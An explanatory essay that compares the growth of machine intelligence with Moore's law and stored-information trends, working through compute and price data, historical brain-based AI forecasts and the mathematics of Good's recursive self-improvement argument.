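# Whether machine intelligence can grow as fast as Moore's law or the world's stored information

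## The question and the growth rates it compares

Machine intelligence is the ability of computers to do work that takes thought when people do it, such as writing software, proving a theorem or planning an experiment. It has risen quickly since about 2010, when the era of deep learning began. Deep learning is a family of methods in which a program adjusts a very large set of internal numbers to fit examples. Two other quantities in computing have grown for longer, and both have grown exponentially, which means by roughly the same percentage each year. One is the number of transistors (the tiny switches that make up a processor) on a chip, which has doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern called Moore's law. The other is the amount of data stored worldwide. Researchers disagree about whether machine intelligence can grow that fast or faster.

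The first question is whether machine intelligence can grow as chips and data do, through a steady supply of money, engineers and equipment from outside. The second is whether it can contribute to its own growth. Designing an AI system takes intelligence, so a more capable system might help produce a still more capable successor, whereas a full hard disk does not help build a larger one. If each improved AI is then better at making the next improvement, the process is called recursive self-improvement. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that this process would end in an "intelligence explosion", a runaway rise in machine intelligence.

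Writers hold four views on this question. Some expect intelligence to grow as fast as computing power, and others, following Good, expect it to grow faster. More sceptical writers hold that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs, because each gain requires more input than the last. The most restrictive view is that a machine cannot raise its own intelligence at all without new information from outside.

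An AI model is produced by training, a process that adjusts the model's internal numbers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when a new method halves the compute needed. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers also combine benchmark scores into a single index, or estimate the length of task a model can finish, though it is disputed whether doubling is meaningful on any of these scales.

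### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Suppose three quantities all start at 1 and reach 2 after two years. They are hard to tell apart during those two years but diverge widely over the next two.

| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

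Linear growth adds the same amount each year, here one half. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, here about 1.41, so every doubling takes two years. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the quantity. Here the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

One equation covers all three cases. Write x for the quantity and dx/dt for the speed at which it grows:

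dx/dt = k · x^m

Here k is a constant and m sets how strongly the current size of x affects its growth. When m = 0, size has no effect and growth is linear. Values of m between 0 and 1 give growth that speeds up but is slower than exponential, and m = 1 gives exponential growth. Any m above 1 gives hyperbolic growth. The right-hand column of the table uses m = 2 and k = 1/4, which gives x = 4/(4 − t) after t years. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic curve can only describe growth for a limited time, until some input runs out and the growth slows.

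Exponential growth can be slow if the rate is low, even though the word suggests rapid growth in everyday speech. In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten gave the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. Its balance grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double.

The shape of a curve also doesn't show what drives it. The savings account grows exponentially because interest earns interest, while transistor counts grew exponentially because an industry kept spending on research and factories. A graph of AI capability could look the same whether progress feeds itself or depends on outside inputs like that spending. The difference would show if the outside inputs stopped growing. Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that would still speed up with the number of people and chips held fixed. To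 say that AI can progress this way is a much stronger claim than to say that its capabilities are rising.

To compare growth rates it helps to turn them into doubling times. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, its doubling time in years is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 41% a year gives 0.693 / 0.344, or two years. The popular shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works for small rates but fails for large ones: at 58% a year it gives 1.2 years, when the right answer is 1.5. For fast growth, sources usually report a yearly multiple instead. A quantity that grows 2.5-fold a year doubles in ln 2 / ln 2.5 = 0.76 years, or nine months.

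### Moore's law

Gordon Moore was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, when he drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) based his forecast on cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them. But a crowded chip is more likely to contain a flaw, and the maker has to throw flawed chips away. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number in between, which was 50 in 1965. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975, which amounts to doubling every year for ten years. He thought the rate was safe in the short term and "a bit more uncertain" after that.

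The forecast held. Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, examined what had produced the roughly 65,000-fold rise implied by yearly doubling since 1959. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these account for a factor of 640, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore credited that remainder to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on isolation and wiring. This had contributed more than either of the other sources, but he saw room for at most another factor of four from it. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

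The 65,000-fold rise was 16 doublings in 16 years, and cleverness supplied between six and seven of them. Without those, about nine doublings remain, or one every 1.7 years, which is close to the new rate. The smooth growth described by Moore's law was thus the product of separate improvements, one of which could end while the others continued.

A third figure, 18 months, is common in writing about AI. It came from David House, an executive at Intel, which Moore co-founded. House was predicting chip performance, which he expected to rise faster than the number of transistors because the transistors would also become faster. Moore said "I never said 18 months" in an interview with Scientific American, *Gordon E. Moore*, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore’s Law* notes that he never formally agreed to the change.

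The confusion matters for forecasts that rely on the law. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, an early philosophical paper on when machines might surpass people, Bostrom (1998) stated Moore's law as a doubling of processor speed every 18 months. In a note, he conceded that it is unclear whether the law describes density or speed, and whether the doubling period is one year, two years, or whatever the latest data show. He proposed restating it as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. That is sensible to track, but it is not the quantity Moore described, and the two need not grow at the same rate. In what follows, Moore's law means that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

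### The end of Dennard scaling

For thirty years density and speed rose together, thanks to a relationship that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out in 1974. The power a switching transistor draws is proportional to its capacitance, the square of its voltage and its switching frequency. If every dimension of the transistor and its voltage shrink by a factor of s, capacitance falls by s and the squared voltage by s², while the transistor can switch s times faster, so its power falls by s². Its area also falls by s², so power per square millimetre stays the same, and the chip can hold more transistors that run faster without getting hotter. Moore had anticipated part of this in 1965, when he wrote that shrinking a circuit would allow higher speed for the same power per unit area.

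Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s, when voltages could no longer fall in step with transistor size. Transistors kept shrinking, but designers could not run them all faster without overheating the chip. In slides on the future of processors, the computer architect John Hennessy listed power as the key constraint from then on. Energy efficiency also improved more slowly. According to the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century, but when he and Samuel Naffziger went back to the data in 2016, they found a doubling time of 2.6 years for the period after 2000. In 2018 David Patterson, another leading computer architect, told an O'Reilly conference on AI that standard microprocessors had improved by only 3% in the previous year, after a long era in which performance doubled every 18 months. That earlier rate, known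 as House's rule, had depended on Dennard scaling.

It is less clear whether Moore's law itself has ended. Microprocessor architects report that since about 2010 semiconductors have advanced somewhat more slowly than the law predicts. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, considered the law dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, held the opposite view. Transistor density is also hard for outsiders to judge, because process labels such as "5 nm" and "3 nm" no longer match the size of any part of a transistor, and a chip's transistor count depends on its area as well as its density. I hesitate to give a doubling time for 2026.

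Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that the chips AI developers use have improved slightly more slowly than the two-year doubling of Moore's law. Specialised designs, which drop the general-purpose features that machine learning does not need, have kept AI hardware improving while ordinary processors stalled.

### The growth of AI computing power

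Bostrom's preferred quantity, computing power per dollar, now has a good estimate for AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, divided the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then sped up sharply as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The estimate uses the peak speeds on makers' specification sheets, which real workloads seldom reach, and twelve quarters dominated by one change of generation are weak evidence of a long-run trend. Still, the two-year doubling time of Moore's law lies within the interval, so AI chips' performance per dollar has been growing at about the same rate.

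Total computing power has grown far faster, because buyers have also spent far more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, shows that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It shows roughly sixfold growth in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant.

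Those figures describe new sales. Epoch AI estimates that the installed stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, which corresponds to doubling in seven and a half months. The stock can grow faster than sales for a while because, after the surge of 2023, each quarter's purchases were large compared with the few chips already installed. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth should slow towards the same rate. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the headline figure in its *Data Insights* in November 2026 was 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity in a year, which fits that slowdown.

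The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that global AI compute had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit. These chips would need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes. The largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has an estimated capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the record for one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

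Epoch AI published quarterly spending figures alongside its price estimates, and they show roughly how much of this growth came from better technology. Spending on the chips in the sample rose 16-fold, from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. The computing power bought per quarter therefore rose 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that increase came from higher spending and the rest from better performance per dollar. Spending cannot keep growing at that rate for long. It was about $240 billion a year at the end of 2025, and if it continued to grow 2.7-fold annually, it would pass $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy, in about six years.

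The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster still. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the training compute of notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and calls this growth a major driver of better capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced systems trained mainly on text, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones. The cost of training rose about 3.5-fold a year.

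Even raw computing power understates how much work the hardware can do. *Data Insights* also reports that capacity for agentic inference, which means running trained models on tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold in the year in which compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting arithmetic operations therefore doesn't measure the growth of useful output, let alone the growth of intelligence.

### The growth of stored information

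*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) is the standard measurement of the world's information. It covers 60 analogue and digital technologies, from paper and vinyl to hard disks, between 1986 and 2007. Storage capacity grew by 23% a year, doubling every 3.3 years. The computing capacity of general-purpose computers grew by 58% a year, doubling every 18 months. Two-way telecommunication capacity grew by 28% a year, and broadcasting capacity by 6%.

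Over the 21 years of the study, growth of 23% a year multiplies storage about 77 times, while growth of 58% a year multiplies computing nearly 15,000 times. Computing grew faster than the 41% a year of Moore's law because the study added up all the machines in the world, so much of the growth came from the spread of computers as well as from better chips.

There is little more recent evidence on storage. Hilbert published an update in 2014, and the two studies together suggest that installed capacity grew 20% to 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 to 3.8 years. His next update, in 2017, covered only telecommunication. Applying this historical storage rate to 2026 therefore assumes that building AI data centres has not changed it much.

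Larger figures for the "digital universe" often measure something other than storage capacity. The market-research firm IDC put the digital universe of 2007 at 281 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion billion bytes), and Hilbert and López put the world's storage capacity that year at about 290. The near-match is a coincidence, because IDC counted data that people and machines created or copied during the year, much of which nobody kept.

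A byte is also a poor unit for information. An uncompressed recording can take up ten times the space of a compressed one and contain the same song. Hilbert and López corrected for this by converting everything into "optimally compressed" bytes, the size files would have under the best compression available in 2007. The correction is large because better compression alone allowed the same telecommunication hardware to carry about three times as much information in 2007 as in 1986. Scientific American's *Down in the Data Dumps* singled out the distinction between data and information as a key feature of the study.

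However, compression solves only part of the problem. A million disks holding the same film take up a million times the capacity of one but hold no more knowledge. Sharper video fills more space and tells the viewer little that is new. Roger Bohn and James Short estimated in 2009 that the bytes Americans consumed had grown by 5.4% a year since 1980, but the hours they spent consuming them had grown by 2.6%. Knowledge, in the sense of true and usable understanding, has no agreed measure, and the amount of text from which a language model can usefully learn is a different quantity.

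### The rates side by side

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, original forecast | 1965–1975 | 100% | 1 year | Moore |
| Components per chip, revised forecast | from about 1980 | 41% | 2 years | Moore |
| Performance of machine-learning chips | to 2024 | 35% | 2.3 years | Rahman |
| AI-chip performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
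| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 150% | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Installed AI computing power | 2025 | about 200% | 7.6 months | Epoch AI |
| Training compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | 400% | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |
| General-purpose computing capacity | 1986–2007 | 58% | 1.5 years | Hilbert and López |
| Two-way telecommunication capacity | 1986–2007 | 28% | 2.8 years | Hilbert and López |
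| Stored information | 1986–2007 | 23% | 3.3 years | Hilbert and López |

Over ten years, a quantity that kept pace with Moore's law would grow 32-fold, while one that kept pace with the world's stored information would grow eightfold. Training compute would grow almost ten-million-fold at its recent rate, though hardly anyone expects that, given the cost. Someone who says intelligence will keep up with computing could mean any of these rates, and the choice changes the forecast by several orders of magnitude.

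The rows also differ in what drives their growth. Better chips come from research, and a capable enough AI could in principle contribute to it. The fastest-growing rows depend mostly on budgets and construction, which a smarter machine would influence less directly. Every row measures an input to machine intelligence, but none shows how much intelligence increases when that input doubles. The simplest answer, and one of the oldest, is that intelligence grows at the same rate as the input.

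## The view that intelligence keeps pace with computing power

The oldest form of this view compares computers with the brain. If thinking is a kind of computation, the brain performs some number of operations per second, and a computer that performs as many could think equally well with the right program. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on this argument from the early 1970s. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) wrote, "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power."

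In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec drew his evidence from the history of AI research. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI groups bought ever cheaper machines as their funding shrank. A typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) throughout that period, and progress was slow. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles across country. Chess programs had never been held to 1 MIPS, because computer makers lent their best machines to run them, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

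### Estimating the brain and reading off a date

Moravec began with the retina, since robot vision programs did similar work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so scaling up the estimate for the retina gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec checked this figure against Deep Blue, whose chess hardware he rated at about a thirtieth of it. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

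The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but a $20 million machine was too expensive to use for imitating one person. He therefore asked when $1,000 would buy enough computing power. By his figures, computer capacity had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Extending this trend, he projected that home computers would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s.

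Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the method. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020, and predicted human-level AI by 2029. He also argued that the doubling time of computing power would keep shrinking, which would make growth faster than exponential.

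Bostrom was more careful and worked with a range. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower end and obtained the upper end by counting signals between brain cells:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits ≈ 10¹⁷ operations per second

The fastest computer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, about six doublings short of the lower figure and sixteen short of the upper. Assuming that computing power doubled every 12 or 18 months, Bostrom estimated that computers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He added that Moore's law was of little use for predicting more than about fifteen years ahead, and that leading AI laboratories might get this computing power up to a decade later than the owners of the best supercomputers. In 2008 he clarified that he thought superintelligence, an intellect much smarter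 than the best humans in practically every field, had less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

The brain estimate is the weakest step, but errors in it change the predicted date surprisingly little. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his own estimate rose from 10¹² in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. If computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years. The doubling time matters much more. A millionfold increase takes 20 years if computing power doubles every year and 40 if it doubles every two years.

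### What became of the dates

The hardware arrived roughly on schedule. Bostrom recorded in a postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005. China's Sunway TaihuLight passed 10¹⁷ in 2016, near the early end of his range. Moravec's forecast for cheap machines also held up fairly well. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, has a peak speed of about 8 × 10¹³ single-precision operations per second. Kurzweil's forecast of 10¹⁶ operations per second for $1,000 was too early. On the same measure as the Nvidia card, $1,000 still bought less than a hundredth of that speed in 2022. At the recent doubling time for AI chips of 1.7 years, closing the gap would take about thirteen years.

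The first machines that were fast enough were not intelligent. In 2005, after computers had passed the lower threshold, Bostrom noted that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Language models that could converse, write software and answer exam questions spread in the early 2020s, which fits the decade Moravec predicted. But he predicted humanlike robots, and these models are much better with text than with physical work.

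The software also developed differently from the way Bostrom described. He expected neuroscience to supply the basic principles by about 2012. He also wrote that backpropagation, a method of training neural networks by passing errors backwards through them, scaled poorly beyond a few thousand neurons. Today's language models get their abilities from backpropagation in networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Moravec was closer in predicting that large computers "at the factory" would do the learning and that makers would then copy the results into many smaller machines. The forecasters were better at predicting the dates than the reasons for them, so their success is only modest evidence that computing power determines how fast machine intelligence grows.

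Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, had already examined that causal claim by asking whether progress depended on the computer of the typical researcher. If so, funders could speed up AI by dismissing nearly all researchers and buying supercomputers for the few who remained. Moravec replied with a simple model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have brain-scale computers in year 20, while ten researchers sharing the same budget would have them in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time.

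That reply is a concession that research labour matters as well as hardware. Hanson also pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from areas researchers already regarded as limited by computing power. Many had avoided those areas and chosen problems they thought were limited by a program's knowledge. Moravec answered that human intuition needs both enormous speed and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", which leaves open whether the knowledge would accumulate as fast as the hardware improved.

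### Altman's two claims

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the view its best-known modern slogan. In February 2023 he posted that a new version of Moore's law could start soon, in which the "amount of intelligence in the universe" doubles every 18 months. His February 2025 essay *Three Observations* opens with the rule that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of what goes into training and running it, which he called its resources. By resources he meant chiefly training compute, data, and the inference compute that runs the finished model. He based the rule on scaling laws, fitted curves that relate a model's performance to its inputs.

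The rule seems to contradict the slogan. Write I for intelligence and R for resources, and let R grow exponentially at rate g from a starting value R₀:

I = a · ln R and R = R₀ · e^(gt), so I = a · ln R₀ + a · g · t

If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, it grows only linearly when resources grow exponentially. Doubling a logarithm requires squaring the quantity inside it. A developer who started with a thousand times some baseline of resources would need a million times the baseline for the first doubling and 10¹² times for the second. A third doubling, four and a half years after the start on Altman's schedule, would take 10²⁴ times the baseline. No plausible budget grows that fast. Moving the scale's zero point would change the number of doublings but not the linear growth.

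Altman's other two observations offer a way out. One is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. The other is that the social and economic value of linearly rising intelligence is "super-exponential", so that investors have reason to keep paying for it. He asserted the claim about value without deriving it. The claim about cost is easier to test, and it can rescue the slogan if "amount" refers to how much work AI does rather than how clever the best model is:

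amount in use = total spending / price of one task at a fixed level

If the price of a task falls tenfold in a year and spending stays constant, buyers get ten times as many tasks done, and the amount of machine intelligence in use doubles every 3.6 months. If spending also grows 2.5-fold, the amount grows 25-fold. The best model may have improved by only one fixed step that year. On a constant budget, a price fall of 37% a year is enough to double the amount in use every 18 months.

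Altman gave the example of a thousand or a million copies of a software agent that could handle jobs of up to a couple of days, though it would need close supervision and would not have the biggest new ideas. Bostrom had argued that even if software stopped improving, a human-level AI would think twice as fast on hardware twice as fast, and after a few such doublings would be what he called a weak superintelligence. Extra copies and speed are valuable for work the model can already do, but they help less with a problem that none of the copies can solve.

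### How fast the price of a fixed level falls

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. As evidence for the tenfold rule, Altman cited a 150-fold fall in price per token between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But Epoch AI's price table shows a fivefold fall, from $37.50 to $7.50 per million tokens. The larger figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that cost $0.26. People who compared answers on a public voting site rated GPT-4o mini above the original GPT-4, so Altman's example partly holds if GPT-4o mini is substituted for GPT-4o.

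Epoch AI measured the trend more systematically. For scores that leading models had reached on six benchmarks, it found the cheapest models that later matched each score and fitted a line through their prices. The price per token of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI was less sure they would last.

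The price per token can be misleading because newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of working before they answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens each model used to complete a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell about 5-fold a year on the science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics. The central estimate for software-engineering tasks was also about 5-fold, but the data were too sparse to rule out no fall at all. On the science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

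Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the fall in AI prices. To reduce the effect of shrinking profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which accounted for a factor of only about 1.4. Prices still fell about 3-fold a year, which they attributed to better algorithms. On these figures, the price of a fixed level of AI falls much faster than the price of computing, and cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall.

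Meanwhile, the cost of running the record-holding model on these benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost fixed, progress on the science questions was only about half as fast among the models that offered the best performance for their price. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the cost per task has grown because models now complete longer tasks, and that current frontier models cost only roughly 3% of what a human would for tasks of the length at which they succeed half the time.

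The slowest estimates come from studies of the whole market. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Flagship prices showed almost no trend because reasoning models carried a large premium.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated how the price of AI models changes when capability stays the same. The estimate comes from a hedonic index, a method statistical agencies apply to computers, which relates the price of every model on sale to its measured capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Models already on the market hardly changed in price, so almost all of the fall came when new ones entered. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

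Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of completed tasks had fallen. This is only weak evidence that it did not fall, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and Zhu had to apply them to earlier months. Epoch AI announced in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. This matches an estimate by Emberson and Roodman, who tracked the cost of completing tasks across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's task data cannot be used to test that estimate because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

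| What the buyer gets | Period | Fall in price per year | Time for a fixed budget to buy twice as much | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A given level of AI (rule of thumb) | stated in 2025 | 10-fold | 3.6 months | *Three Observations* |
| Tokens at GPT-4's level on science questions | from 2023 to early 2025 | 40-fold | 2.3 months | Epoch AI |
| A benchmark run at a given score | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 months | Gundlach and colleagues |
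| AI at constant quality (headline figure) | to September 2026 | 13-fold | 3.2 months | Epoch AI |
| Tokens from economy and mid-tier models | 2020–2026 | 47% and 36% | 13 and 19 months | Du |
| Tokens at constant capability, all models | 2025–2026 | 40% | 16 months | Zhu |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies track different prices. Epoch AI tracked the price paid by a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's main index gives listings that few people use the same weight as popular ones. When Zhu weighted 56 models by their use on one marketplace in 2025, the estimated price fall was about 21-fold a year, compared with 7-fold without the weights, though both estimates have wide uncertainty intervals.

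In Zhu's data, even the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell by only 37% a year, which suggests that token prices fell more slowly after 2024. Altman's tenfold rule is a fair summary for buyers who shop around for a fixed level of performance, but it overstates the fall in typical list prices. For the 18-month slogan to hold on a constant budget, prices need to fall by only 37% a year. Zhu's central estimate meets that requirement, but the interval around it extends well below 37%.

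### What the slogan leaves undefined

The software engineer Grady Booch and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to Altman's 2023 post because it doesn't define "intelligence". Without a unit, nobody could tell whether the amount of intelligence had doubled. The objection also applies to the 2025 essay, since a logarithm of resources has a numerical value only after someone chooses a scale.

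Defenders of this view can reply that prices let them measure growth without a general definition of intelligence. They can choose a task, such as repairing a particular kind of software fault, and count how many repairs a thousand dollars buys each year. That count has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that it doubled. But growth rates differ between tasks, as the range from 9-fold to 900-fold shows, so a single figure for all intelligence requires some way of weighting the tasks.

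A combined capability score doesn't remove the difficulty. Zhu found that six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale showed a pattern consistent with models having seen the questions during training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but under one standard correction for measurement error it reduced the estimated fall in price from 53% a year to 30%. Two scales can therefore rank models almost identically but differ on the size of the gaps between them, and a claim about doubling depends on the size of those gaps.

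## The view that self-improvement outruns Moore's law

Kurzweil extended Moore's law past the point where $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain, to the point where it would buy the power of a billion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked him why the trend should keep the same pace when machines much faster than human engineers could be designing the chips. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls Kurzweil answering that superintelligence would be what kept the trend going, and that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as their designers became more capable. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match. He argued that if engineers who think at a constant speed produced Moore's law, faster engineers should improve chips faster than that.

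### Good's argument, step by step

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, gave an early version of the argument: once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly follow. Later writers usually quote the version in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which has four steps:

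1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is a definition, and Good assumes that someone builds such a machine. Step 3 then nearly follows, but the definition compares the machine with individuals, whereas large teams design computers. A machine that outperforms every member of a team might still not outperform the team as a whole.

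The explosion first appears in step 4, and the earlier steps don't establish it. Step 3 provides one better machine. For an explosion, that machine must also be a better designer, and the gains must not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale and its successors gain 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 120.

The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis". It holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. This premise rules out shrinking gains but does not fix how long each generation takes. If every generation took ten years, progress could continue forever and still be slower than Moore's law.

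Good was less certain than the word "unquestionably" suggests. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as a company can grow too large. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978. *Technological Singularity* quotes a 1965 passage in which he called it "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine, so he underestimated how hard the first one would be to build. The failed forecasts don't test his claim about what would happen after it was built.

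### What happens when the researchers speed up

The simplest way to give Good's argument a timescale is to assume that machines do the chip research. Suppose human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, and then equally good machine researchers take over, running on the computers they are improving. Their first doubling takes 18 months, as before. They then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes nine months and the third takes four and a half.

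| Doubling | Time it takes | Time elapsed | Computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 months | 18 months | 2 |
| 2nd | 9 months | 27 months | 4 |
| 3rd | 4.5 months | 31.5 months | 8 |
| 4th | 2.25 months | 33.75 months | 16 |
| 10th | about a day | 35.96 months | 1,024 |
| 20th | about 90 seconds | just under 36 months | about 1 million |

The times form a geometric series with a finite sum:

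18 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 18 × 2 = 36 months

The starting figure is House's rule for speed. With the two-year doubling of Moore's law, the sum is four years. Yudkowsky also gives the argument as a differential equation. Let v be computing speed, starting at 1, and let s be the research time the machines experience, in months. Speed doubles with every 18 months of experienced time, and experienced time passes v times as fast as calendar time t:

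v = 2^(s/18) and ds/dt = v, so dv/dt = (ln 2 / 18) · v²

This is hyperbolic growth with m = 2. Its solution is v = 1/(1 − t/26), which becomes infinite after about 26 months. The date is earlier than in the table because the researchers use each gain immediately, without waiting for a full doubling.

Two assumptions produce the infinity. The first is that all research time is thinking time. If three of the original 18 months were spent waiting for a factory, successive doublings would take 18, 10.5 and 6.75 months, eventually approaching three months each. Growth would then be exponential, though still eight times as fast as Moore's law. The second assumption is that each doubling needs the same amount of thought, but Yudkowsky himself notes that Intel has had to invest exponentially more researcher-hours in successive generations of processors.

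If each doubling needs f times as much thought as the one before, and the researchers are also twice as fast, then each doubling takes f/2 times as long as the last. With f = 1, the whole series of doublings takes 36 months. With f = 1.5, the doublings take 18, 13.5 and 10.1 months, and the whole series takes 72 months. With f = 2, every doubling takes 18 months, and with f = 3, the times lengthen from 18 months to 27 and then 40.5. Progress can therefore keep accelerating as research gets harder, as long as each doubling needs less than twice as much thought as the last.

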